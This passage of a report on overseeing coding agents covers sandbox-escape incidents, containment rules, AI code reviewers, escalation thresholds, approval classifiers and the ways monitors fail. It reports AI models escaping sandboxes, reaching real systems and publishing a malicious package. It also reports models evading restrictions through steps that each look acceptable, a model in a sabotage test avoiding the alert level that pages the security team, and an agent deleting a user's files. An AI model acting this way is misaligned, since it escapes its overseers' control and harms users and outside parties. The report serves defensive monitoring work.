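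Other incidents from the same summer show the limits of the test. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) compares failures at four AI companies. Wrong settings gave models from Anthropic and Meta access to the internet, and a connection test can detect such access. OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw, so a test beforehand could have shown that the sandbox was closed. At Moonshot AI, the list of permitted addresses was too broad, but a test that tried to reach a server outside the list would have passed because that server was blocked as intended.

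OpenAI had a closely similar incident to the Opus 4.7 case, also in Irregular's environment. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that a fictional target happened to share its name with a real web domain. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stresses that this was not a sandbox escape. That fairly describes the models' behaviour, but it makes the missing connection test harder to excuse.

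### Changes from August to October

By the end of August, Anthropic had built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, the system blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest security tests to stronger sandboxes and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It had already set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but that effort had not covered evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

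Anthropic now asks outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to follow these rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. It may connect only to the model's own service, and the access keys stay outside.
- The tester verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution.
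- The prompt gives limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no access.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and ends the run if the model exceeds its limits.

The rule about instructions has some experimental support. When researchers replayed part of the Opus 4.7 run, the model continued to interact with the real company's system in about 69% of attempts. When they added an operator's note prohibiting access, it never did. But instructions may become less effective after a few turns. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An agent that runs all night therefore also needs a network block.

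In September, Anthropic reported how other monitors would have handled the first three incidents. These included the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which can deny an action before it runs, and an offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions the auto-mode classifier would deny | Result of the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed, with about 1% of actions flagged |
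| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught, with about 50% of actions in the attack flagged |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model described the harm |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated everything as a simulation on the basis of the model's written reasoning. When it wasn't shown that reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions. The new blocking classifier caught the behaviour reliably in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic built it after learning about the incidents. A connection test doesn't read the model's reasoning, so it can't fail in this way.

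Anthropic expanded its tests of new models to include exercises with a deliberate misconfiguration and no permitted solution. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. Europa Press reports that in October Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring stop such behaviour. Previously, it had cut off access only for some of the riskiest security tests.

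The drawback of the October decision is that a test without internet access may not show everything a model can do. Irregular argues that a full test of a model's security skills requires internet access, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards. Coding teams have an easier choice, because most agents need the internet mainly for packages and documentation, which a team can copy to an internal server. A server that accepted only packages that had been public for at least a day would also have kept out the package that Mythos 5 published.

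### How often agent-written code is vulnerable

A closed sandbox doesn't prevent an agent from omitting the ownership check on Ana's invoice. Three studies from 2025 found very different rates of security flaws in AI-written code.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to ordinary work with coding agents. The researchers collected 200 feature requests from real software projects. SWE-agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 61% of them but code that was also secure for only 10.5%, so about 83% of the working solutions were vulnerable. The rate is probably much lower in everyday work, because the researchers chose requests for which human programmers had also written vulnerable code.

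*BaxBench* (Vero and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to write the server side of web applications, then attacked the results. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 short coding tasks and found a known type of flaw in 45% of the results. Both studies chose tasks in which security mattered and tested models writing code directly, without the chance to run and revise it that an agent usually has.

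In each of these studies, many solutions did what the task required and still had a security flaw, so working code is poor evidence of secure code. The figures don't measure how likely an arbitrary change by an agent is to be vulnerable, since many changes don't touch anything sensitive. The models are also more than a year old.

### Static analysis and AI reviewers

*Static analysis* examines code without running it. A common method follows data from a *source*, where a user can enter something, to a *sink*, where that data could do harm, such as a database command. The tool warns if the data can reach the sink without passing through a check. This works well for flaws with a recognisable pattern, and the same code always gives the same result.

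Such a tool would probably miss the flaw in the invoice page. Looking up an invoice by number is a normal operation, and the tool has no information showing that only the owner should see it. A team could write a rule requiring every page that shows an invoice to call the ownership check, but someone would have to think of that rule first.

An *AI security reviewer* is a language model that reads the code and looks for flaws. It can infer from the word "invoice" and the rest of the program that Ben shouldn't see Ana's invoice. It may also report a problem that a check elsewhere in the program already prevents.

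The two methods can work together. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2025) used GPT-4 to identify the sources and sinks in a project and passed them to CodeQL, a widely used static analysis tool. The paper tested this on 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. In a separate test, the security company Semgrep (2025) had Claude Code and Codex review 11 open-source Python web applications.

| Method | Real flaws found | Precision |
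|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 27 of 120 | About 10% |
| CodeQL with GPT-4 | 55 of 120 | About 15% |
| Claude Code | 46, total unknown | 14% |
| Codex | 21, total unknown | 18% |

The first two rows can be compared with each other, and so can the last two, but the two pairs can't be compared because the tests used different code and different ways of judging warnings. GPT-4 doubled the number of flaws that CodeQL found and slightly raised its precision. Semgrep's test can't measure recall because nobody knows how many flaws the 11 applications contained.

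All four methods gave at least four false warnings for every real flaw. For missing ownership checks like the one on the invoice page, Claude Code did somewhat better, and 22% of its warnings were real. The AI reviewers were also inconsistent. Semgrep ran the same review of one application three times and got 3, 6 and 11 findings. Newer models probably do better, but a team should measure its own reviewer on code with known flaws before trusting it.

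For a nightly run, it makes sense to use static analysis on every change and to save the AI reviewer for changes that affect logins, permissions, payments or data from outside. Running the reviewer several times will find more flaws but also produce more false warnings, so the system needs a way to test each warning.

### Automatic patching

Once a reviewer has found a flaw, an agent can try to fix it. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested this with fully automated systems. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched open-source projects into which the organisers had inserted vulnerabilities. According to DARPA, the systems together found 54 of the inserted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not inserted, and supplied patches for 11.

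The 43 patches cover 80% of the flaws found, but that total combines the results of seven systems, so a team using only one should expect a lower share. Many of the flaws were also the kind that crash a program or trigger an automatic memory check, which gives a patching system a clear signal. The invoice page never crashes, so a patching system needs information about how the page should behave.

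A patch can block the request that exposed a flaw without fixing the flaw. For example, an agent could require longer invoice numbers so that the invoice page refuses Ben's request, but Ben could still read Ana's invoice if he learned its number. The agent could also block every request, which would be secure but useless. The patch therefore has to pass tests of both permitted and forbidden requests, including some that the agent hasn't seen.

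### Confirming a flaw with a reproducing test

A *reproducing test* triggers the suspected flaw and shows its effect. The monitor can require one before it tells anybody about a finding. For the invoice page, it could work as follows:

1. The reviewer states the suspected flaw precisely: a logged-in customer can read another customer's invoice.
2. The monitor starts a copy of the shop in a fresh sandbox and creates two invented customers, Ana and Ben, with one invoice each.
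3. As a control, Ana requests her own invoice. If this fails, the shop isn't working properly and the test can't settle anything.
4. Ben requests Ana's invoice. If he gets it, the monitor has reproduced the behaviour. If the shop refuses, this attempt has not confirmed the flaw.
5. The monitor checks the project's rules to confirm that Ben shouldn't have access. An accountant, for example, might be allowed to read everybody's invoices.
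6. If an agent writes a patch, the monitor repeats both requests. Ana must still get her invoice, Ben must not, and the project's other tests must pass.
7. The monitor reports the flaw together with the test, the result and any patch.

The team can make the last check of a patch permanent by adding Ben's request to its test suite. If a later agent removes the ownership check, that test will fail.

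Suppose an AI reviewer gives 100 warnings and 15 are real, so its precision is 15%. If the reproducing step confirms 12 of the 15 real flaws and wrongly confirms two of the 85 false ones, a person receives 14 reports, 12 of them real. Precision rises to 86%, but the person doesn't see the other three real flaws, which may depend on exact timing or on a setting that exists only in the live system. The monitor should therefore keep a list of unconfirmed warnings rather than record them as false.

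Whoever runs the test also has to keep it away from real systems. An agent trying to prove a flaw has much the same job as the models in the capture-the-flag exercises, and it could mistake a live website for its test copy. The monitor should give the agent invented data and no working credentials for the live service, and run the connection test before the agent starts.

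## Deciding which problems reach a human

A reproducing test can cut 100 security warnings to 14 reports, but a person still has to read those 14, and the monitor must either wake someone or wait until morning. *Escalation* means passing a problem to a human who must decide what to do about it.

Logs and alerts don't require anyone to make a decision. A permission prompt does, but it appears because of the type of action, such as running a shell command, even if nothing suggests that the action is harmful. An escalation starts from evidence of a problem and stays open until someone takes responsibility for it.

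### When an interruption is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a problem is real, *L* the loss a person could prevent by acting now, and *C* the cost of interrupting that person. If the monitor interrupts, the team pays *C* whether or not the problem is real. If it stays silent, the expected loss is *p* · *L*. So the monitor should interrupt when

*p* · *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

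If an interruption costs $10 and can prevent a $500 loss, the threshold for alerting a person is a 2% chance that the problem is real. At 2%, 50 interruptions cost $500 and, on average, one of them saves $500. The team should therefore accept up to 49 false alarms for each real problem, if the person reads all 50 messages with equal care.

*L* includes only the loss that a person can still prevent. If the monitor has already halted a looping agent, a person can't reduce its spending any further. People also overlook problems, so if a person recognises a real problem with probability *q*, the condition becomes *p* · *q* · *L* > *C*. With *q* at 50%, the threshold for *p* doubles to 4%.

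The rule works with averages, which is a weakness when the harm is irreversible. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 0.001% chance of losing $1 million have the same expected loss of $10, but the second loss could close a small company. A probability as small as 0.001% is also hard to estimate well. If an action can't be undone, the monitor should hold it until a person answers, because holding usually only delays the work.

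The rule also doesn't account for the reviewer's limited time. If 60 problems pass the threshold and the reviewer can handle only 12, the monitor should rank them by expected preventable loss per minute of review. A problem with an expected loss of $60 that takes five minutes to check comes before one with an expected loss of $200 that takes an hour.

How long a problem can wait for a person depends on how quickly it does harm. A leak can be over in a second, so a person who responds after 20 minutes can't prevent it. The monitor therefore has to block the action first and then refer it to a person. A loss that grows by $3 an hour can often wait until morning, when interrupting someone is also less disruptive.

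Finally, the rule evaluates each alert as if it were the only one. If a faulty image breaks 200 sandboxes, the monitor could send 200 messages at a total cost of $2,000. A person needs only one message to fix the image, so the other 199 prevent almost no further harm.

### Sorting the three overnight faults

On the night with 200 agents, suppose that waking somebody costs $100, counting the next day's lost work.

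| Fault | What the monitor does first | What a person could still prevent | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping agent | Steers it, then halts it | A few hours' delay to one task | In the morning summary |
| Full disk | Moves the edits to a new sandbox | Failures in other teams' work on the same disk | To the disk's owners, at once if other runs are failing |
| Open network | Pauses the run and cuts the connection | Misuse of stolen code or keys, or the spread of a malicious package | At once |

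The loop is almost certainly a real problem, but it can wait because the monitor has stopped the spending. The open network may have done no harm, but it can still be worth waking somebody to check. As an invented example, suppose that waking somebody costs $100, that there is a 2% chance something harmful got in or out, and that acting before morning would save $20,000 if it did. The expected saving is $400, and the call would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. A monitor that ranked problems by how likely they were to be real would wrongly put the loop ahead of the open network.

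### Blocking checks and trailing checks

*Watcher*, from the British AI safety company Apollo Research, describes a monitor that sits between a coding agent and its tools. The monitor's *blocking* checks examine an action before it runs, and its *trailing* checks periodically examine the whole run in the background. An action gets a blocking check if it could cause irreversible harm by itself.

Blocking checks go through up to four stages:

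1. Fixed rules compare the tool call with known patterns. They approve harmless commands such as `git status` and can send others, such as `git push`, straight to a person.
2. A small, fast model reads the call and the user's latest message, and approves what is clearly safe.
3. A larger model reads more of the run, along with the person's recent decisions, and gives the action a risk score.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, set at 6 by default for commands and edits, a person decides.

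Most safe actions pass in the first two stages, in under two seconds, and Apollo puts the total overhead at 1% to 5%. Anthropic also runs the filter that needs less compute first when it scans old transcripts, but in Apollo's system the agent has to wait for the result.

The escalation rule needs a probability, so before using a score of 6, a team would have to record how often actions with that score turned out to be real problems. The team should also set a lower threshold for commands that can reach a live database than for edits that version control can undo.

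Trailing checks look for patterns that no single action reveals. In Apollo's example, a user asks for a fix to a login bug. The agent fixes it, then restructures another module, rewrites the tests and says everything works. Each edit is ordinary, but together they go far beyond the request. The monitor scores the run on nine kinds of failure, including this one, and can add a correction to the agent's context. A person can read the scores later, so most of these problems need no interruption.

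Some patterns are too serious to leave for later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for very long tasks sometimes got around restrictions through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that follows the whole run. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low-severity.

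### Judging a command by its effects

A blocking check can also fail because the text of a command doesn't show what the command will do. A file in each project defines what `make clean` deletes, so the same command can remove temporary build files in one project and the source code in another. A person reading the approval prompt has the same difficulty.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPER, a system that runs an agent's command before judging it. CAPER takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command without network access, and summarises the file changes, attempted connections and reads of secret files. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. CAPER then either keeps the result or restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

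In a test of 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deleted or overwrote files, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with CAPER and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including Claude Code's automatic approver. CAPER blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. On a broader benchmark, CAPER's harm rate was 6.7%, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the other systems. CAPER can't reverse anything outside the sandbox, so a command that has to change a live service still needs another kind of check.

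### Overlapping rules

A monitor with many rules can interrupt people often even if each rule is fairly accurate, because a false match on any one rule is enough to interrupt someone. Beno (2026) measured this in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* using 23 rules about actions such as permanently deleting data or reading credentials. The tests used *decision models*, which return a probability for each question without writing any text.

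When each rule had only a one-sentence definition, the model Jev 1.14 wrongly reported a match in about 2.5% of individual checks, but it would have interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to the definitions lowered the share of harmless actions interrupted to 4.8% and raised recall from 89.3% to 98.2%. Changing a threshold normally improves one of these two measures at the expense of the other, so vague rules were probably a large part of the problem. On a smaller set of new scenarios, the share of harmless actions interrupted fell from 25% to 6.7%.

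The tool calls were synthetic, and Beno works for a company that is building these rules into its product. Some of the harmless actions were designed to resemble dangerous ones, so the rate in ordinary work may be lower. But if 200 agents each took 100 harmless actions in a night, a rate of 4.8% would mean 960 interruptions. Most blocked actions therefore have to go back to the agent with a reason, rather than to a person.

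### Grouping and ranking alerts

A monitor can group alerts by comparing their error messages, sandbox images and times. If 40 agents on one image report the same missing package within ten minutes, the monitor sends one message with the number of agents and a few examples, and updates the number as it grows. Grouping can hide a separate problem. For example, an outage may cause refused connections in 39 sandboxes while a cancelled key causes the same error in the fortieth. The message should list every affected run, and the monitor should open a new alert for any run that doesn't recover with the rest.

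GitHub applies this to a large set of automated agents. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes a project with 236 *agentic workflows*, which are automated jobs that agents carry out. One of them reviews the others by reading their logs, failures and results. On 27 May 2026, the review took 10.7 minutes and sorted what it found in several ways:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Two reporting workflows had failed every time for at least five days | The reviewer opened an issue, a task for the maintainers |
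| A permission fault was blocking at least three groups of agents | Weekly report, priority P1 |
| A build fault with a 37% failure rate had lasted over 90 days | Weekly report, described as P0, the highest priority |
| 87 workflows had no recent runs | Weekly report, for their owners to review |

Nobody had to notice the two failing workflows, and a single failed run would not have produced an issue. Five days is a reasonable wait for a daily news report but far too long for an open network, so a team also needs faster checks. Giving a problem high priority doesn't get it fixed unless somebody is responsible for it, as the 90-day fault shows.

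GitHub's *MonitorOps* recommends the same approach more generally. It advises teams to post a regular summary and to "open or update issues" when the same problem passes a threshold. Updating an existing issue keeps a lasting fault from producing a new message every day.

### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI monitors its own staff's coding agents on a much larger scale. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports the figures OpenAI published in March. A monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning, actions and their results. Within 30 minutes, the monitor assigns a category and severity level and sends suspicious cases to people.

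Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and many of those came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation triggered the highest level. If there were 20 million runs, about one in 20,000 reached a person. That is about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read properly. Most of the problems involved agents trying too hard to finish a task and working around restrictions.

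Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitoring system, but that could still be up to 20,000 of 20 million runs. These runs came mainly from custom or local set-ups, where problems may be more or less common than elsewhere. OpenAI's 30-minute delay, which began only once a session had ended, is also too long to catch some kinds of harm in time. The malicious package published by one of Anthropic's models spread within an hour.

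The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is useful evidence that it catches the problems people notice, but it isn't a good measure of recall, because employees mostly notice conspicuous problems and may miss the same well-hidden ones as the monitor. If they had instead reported 30 randomly chosen problems, a perfect result would suggest recall above 90%, since a monitor with 90% recall would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how many problems the monitor misses in real use. The count of 1,000 also doesn't show how many alerts were correct.

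By September, OpenAI had extended the monitoring to all internal use of the model Astra with tools, including training runs and evaluations, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The monitoring system can page people who are able to stop the work. OpenAI also introduced a similar system for customers. It runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a potentially severe problem, although harm can occur before it reacts. In some products, the user can read an explanation and resume. For some requests through OpenAI's API, the system can send an alert but can't pause anything.

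The system card also shows how much the severity threshold affects the number of cases sent to people. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 internal coding tasks and had a monitor rate each result from 0 to 4. The monitor rated 13.62% of the tasks 1 or 2, often for faults such as overstated confidence. It rated only 34 tasks 3, which means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and none 4. Escalating every task rated 1 or higher would have sent people about 7,400 cases instead of 34.

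A monitor can also detect a problem but rank it too low. In a sabotage test, the smaller model GPT-6 Sol sometimes avoided the priority level at which OpenAI's system pages the security team. A team should therefore have someone read a random sample of the lower-ranked cases to check that the threshold is right.

### How people respond to frequent prompts

Claude Code users see many permission prompts and approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they do object when they have something meaningful to judge.

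Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's automatic approver blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

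| | Approver blocked it | Approver allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both the person and the approver, the person would have stopped only six that the approver let through. The 2% threshold from the earlier example rises to about 15% when *q* is 13.6%, and to 40% when *q* is 5%.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose. They might be more careful with their own files. A rare message that explains why something looks wrong should also get more attention than the fifty-first routine prompt.

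Other evidence suggests that people's attention declines. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how people review code that agents submit to open-source projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they put less effort into comments. Their approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The researchers think habit and a growing workload are the better explanation, though the reviewers may instead have learned which agents to trust.

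Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions this way more often than others. Awareness of the risks alone evidently doesn't make people read approval prompts, though the survey can't show whether it has any effect.

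Many people eventually switch permission prompts off. Anthropic reports that users start 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effects clear, with some reports involving both. A tool that asks too often may therefore get less human oversight than one that asks rarely.

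### Automatic approval

Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic approver, replaces most of these prompts. It has been the default mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing within the project need no check. For most other actions, a language model makes a quick yes-or-no decision. If it flags an action, it examines the same information again with more reasoning.

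The approver reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. The second look makes it less cautious:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The right-hand column covers 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both checks could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In later tests with deliberate attacks by Apollo, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the approver.

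When the approver blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds a safer way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and goes back to manual approval. If 200 agents each take 100 harmless actions and the approver wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, that makes 80 wrong blocks, but most would only require the agent to retry rather than a person to step in. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it can't ask anyone, so it ends the run at either limit. A team that leaves agents alone overnight therefore needs a separate way for them to alert a person.

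### Fewer interruptions or more

The main reason to interrupt people less often is that each needless prompt makes them less likely to notice the one that matters. Unanswered prompts also stop work, so an agent that asks a question just after everyone has gone home sits idle all night. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default.

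Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

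The case against interrupting people less is that the user often has information the monitor lacks. Only the user can say whether "clean up the branches" included the ones on the shared server, and the approver tends to get such questions wrong. Asking takes a few seconds, and a wrong guess could delete a colleague's work. With fewer interruptions, nobody else is likely to catch what the monitor misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

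People can supervise an agent without approving every step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Supervising this way depends on somebody watching, so it offers little protection overnight.

On balance, the evidence favours replacing routine prompts with automatic checks and asking a human only when permission is unclear or the harm would be irreversible. A team can also reduce interruptions by making more actions reversible, which doesn't require trusting the monitor more. If a sandbox has a recent snapshot and no access to live systems, *L* is small and few problems are worth interrupting someone for. In the survey of 203 developers, more than half of the answers about what would justify giving agents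 more freedom were firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo them.

### What the message should contain

A person can decide quickly only if the escalation contains the right facts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. An escalation should also include the evidence, what the monitor has already done and the decision the person needs to make.

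For the open-network run, the message could report that one sandbox reached an outside server at 12:40 a.m. and downloaded a package, and that the monitor has paused the run and cut the connection. It would also name the package, list any keys in the sandbox and give the results of the same connection test in the other 199 sandboxes. The person then has to decide whether to cancel the keys and whether to let the other agents continue. If nobody answers within 15 minutes, the monitor should call the next person on the list and keep the sandbox paused.

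## How far a monitor can be trusted

When faults are rare, even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 runs are faulty, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate flags 90 of the faulty runs and 999 of the 99,900 healthy ones. Only 8.3% of those 1,089 alerts are real. At five minutes per alert, a reviewer would need 91 hours to check them all, including 83 hours on healthy runs.

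### What a second stage adds

A second monitor can recheck just the flagged runs, as Claude did in Anthropic's large scan. If it has the same recall and false alarm rate as the first monitor, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, it confirms 81 of the 90 real faults and about 10 of the 999 false alarms. The reviewer then gets 91 alerts, 89% of them real, but misses nine real faults that the first monitor caught and the second rejected.

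The assumption that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes is a strong one. The first monitor flagged the 999 healthy runs, and whatever caused it to flag them may cause the second to flag them too.

| Second stage | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Repeats 30% of the false alarms | 81 | 300 | 21% |
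| Gives the same verdict every time | 90 | 999 | 8% |

So a team has to measure the second monitor's false alarm rate on the runs that the first monitor flags, not on ordinary runs.

A second stage of this kind also can't recover the ten faults that the first stage missed. To catch those, both monitors have to read every run, and either one must be able to raise an alert. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would together miss one fault instead of ten, but false alarms would roughly double to 1,988. If the second monitor misses eight of the same ten faults, the team gets nearly as many extra false alarms but finds only two more faults.

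### Errors that a monitor shares with the agent

When the monitor and the working agent run on the same model, the monitor may make the same mistake that caused a fault and so miss it. That may be one reason the judges Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident about the agents' patches.

Codex has an automatic reviewer that decides whether an agent may act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI made the reviewer a separate agent because the working agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the action. Separating them removes that pressure but doesn't fill gaps in the model's knowledge. The reviewer is also an OpenAI model, and Navigara's *Charley Cunningham*, a page on one developer's changes to Codex,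 describes a version that used the working agent's own model when GPT-5.4 was unavailable.

A reviewing model from another company might make different mistakes. The software-testing company mabl had Claude review code by default and Codex on request. Its post *When the Codex review catches blocking issues the Claude review missed* (2026) reports that Codex caught serious problems that Claude had missed. The post doesn't establish whether this was because Codex is a different model or because the code was reviewed a second time. A second Claude review of the same changes would help settle this. Semgrep's repeated reviews gave different results, so a second Claude review would probably have caught something new too.

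### Runs outside the monitor's coverage

A recall figure applies only to the runs that the monitor reads. The unread runs may be a tiny share of the total, as at OpenAI, but they can be unusually risky.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said this happened most often when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home folder so it could use a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A measurement of the automatic reviewer's accuracy would not have included runs like these, because the reviewer was not checking them.

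A monitor may also check only some of the actions in a run. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, the reviewer examined only the 720 that needed to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had reduced the reviewer's share further by approving in advance every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes without review.

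A team can check whether a monitor saw every run by comparing its list of runs with a list from another source. If the platform started 200 sandboxes and the monitor has 198 traces, two runs were not monitored. That other list should not depend on the monitor's own search, because a faulty search made Anthropic's first scan miss the transcripts containing the January incident.

### Silence and hidden failures

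A crashed monitor raises no alerts, but a working monitor may also raise none on a night when nothing goes wrong. A crash is easier to notice if the monitor often raises false alarms. With a 5% false alarm rate and 200 healthy runs a night, a working monitor should raise about ten false alarms, and the chance of it raising none is about 1 in 28,000. With a 0.1% rate, it would raise none on 82% of healthy nights, so a night without alerts is almost no evidence of a crash.

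A monitor needs to be tested too. A heartbeat signal shows that it is running, but not that it can detect faults. A stronger check is to feed the monitor a harmless fake fault every hour and warn a person if it raises no alert.

Another option is to stop the work when the monitor fails. According to Navigara's page, the Codex reviewer blocks an action if it times out, fails to start or returns a garbled answer. Software that does this *fails closed*, and its users soon notice when it breaks. A background monitor that reads agents' runs doesn't block anything, so it can fail unnoticed for weeks.

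The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz had a similar experience with an agent that works through his email. Its reported error rate was zero for six weeks, then rose to 15% and later to 34%, because a fix had exposed failures that previously went unreported. Before the fix, 21 email threads had been stuck in an error state, the oldest for 18 days, and Tunguz counted 112 recoveries made with hand-written database commands. The system now reports each failure at once, retries up to four times and then sets the task aside as failed.

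Retries can also hide failures. If a third of attempts fail independently and the system allows four retries, only 1 task in 243 fails every time. A chart of finished tasks would show a 0.4% failure rate, but the team would pay for about 49% more attempts than tasks. Tunguz's system has no threads in an error state today, and that zero means more than the earlier one only because the system now records failed attempts. He still has to step in for expired logins, memory limits and a model that describes the work without doing it.

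### Thresholds from an older model

When an alert threshold goes out of date, no error message appears. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* reports that GPT-5.5 needs significantly fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for comparable results. If a nightly job usually took one million tokens, an alert set three standard deviations higher, using the spread Smékal measured, would fire at 2.4 million. If the new model needs only 600,000 tokens, that threshold is now four times the usual amount, and a loop can waste 1.8 million tokens before the alert fires, up from 1.4 million.

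A model change that reduces token use may still raise the cost in dollars. A post in OpenAI's *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread* points out that GPT-5.5 has higher rates than GPT-5.4, so switching models can leave a token threshold too high and a dollar threshold too low.

An agent's behaviour can also drift without a new model. In October 2025, the Codex team investigated complaints that the agent had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Sottiaux, writing as Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some caused by new features such as automatic shortening of the conversation history, but no single large fault.

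New tasks can also make a threshold unreliable, as they did for StopLoss. A team should therefore rerun a fixed set of tasks after every change of model or harness and use the results to recalibrate its thresholds.

### Monitoring that uses up the budget

In late June 2026, Codex users complained that their usage limits were running out much faster than before. 虎嗅网's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) reports that one developer's five-hour allowance fell to zero after a single message.

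OpenAI first blamed a monitor's false alarm, saying its anti-abuse and anti-fraud systems had wrongly restricted some accounts. It published this diagnosis about six hours after it began investigating on 26 June, judging by the times in Pulsetic's *Codex Usage Limits Depleting Faster Than Expected* (2026). The diagnosis was incomplete, and a few days later Sottiaux wrote that "There wasn't one central issue", in a post logged by the website Codex Resets.

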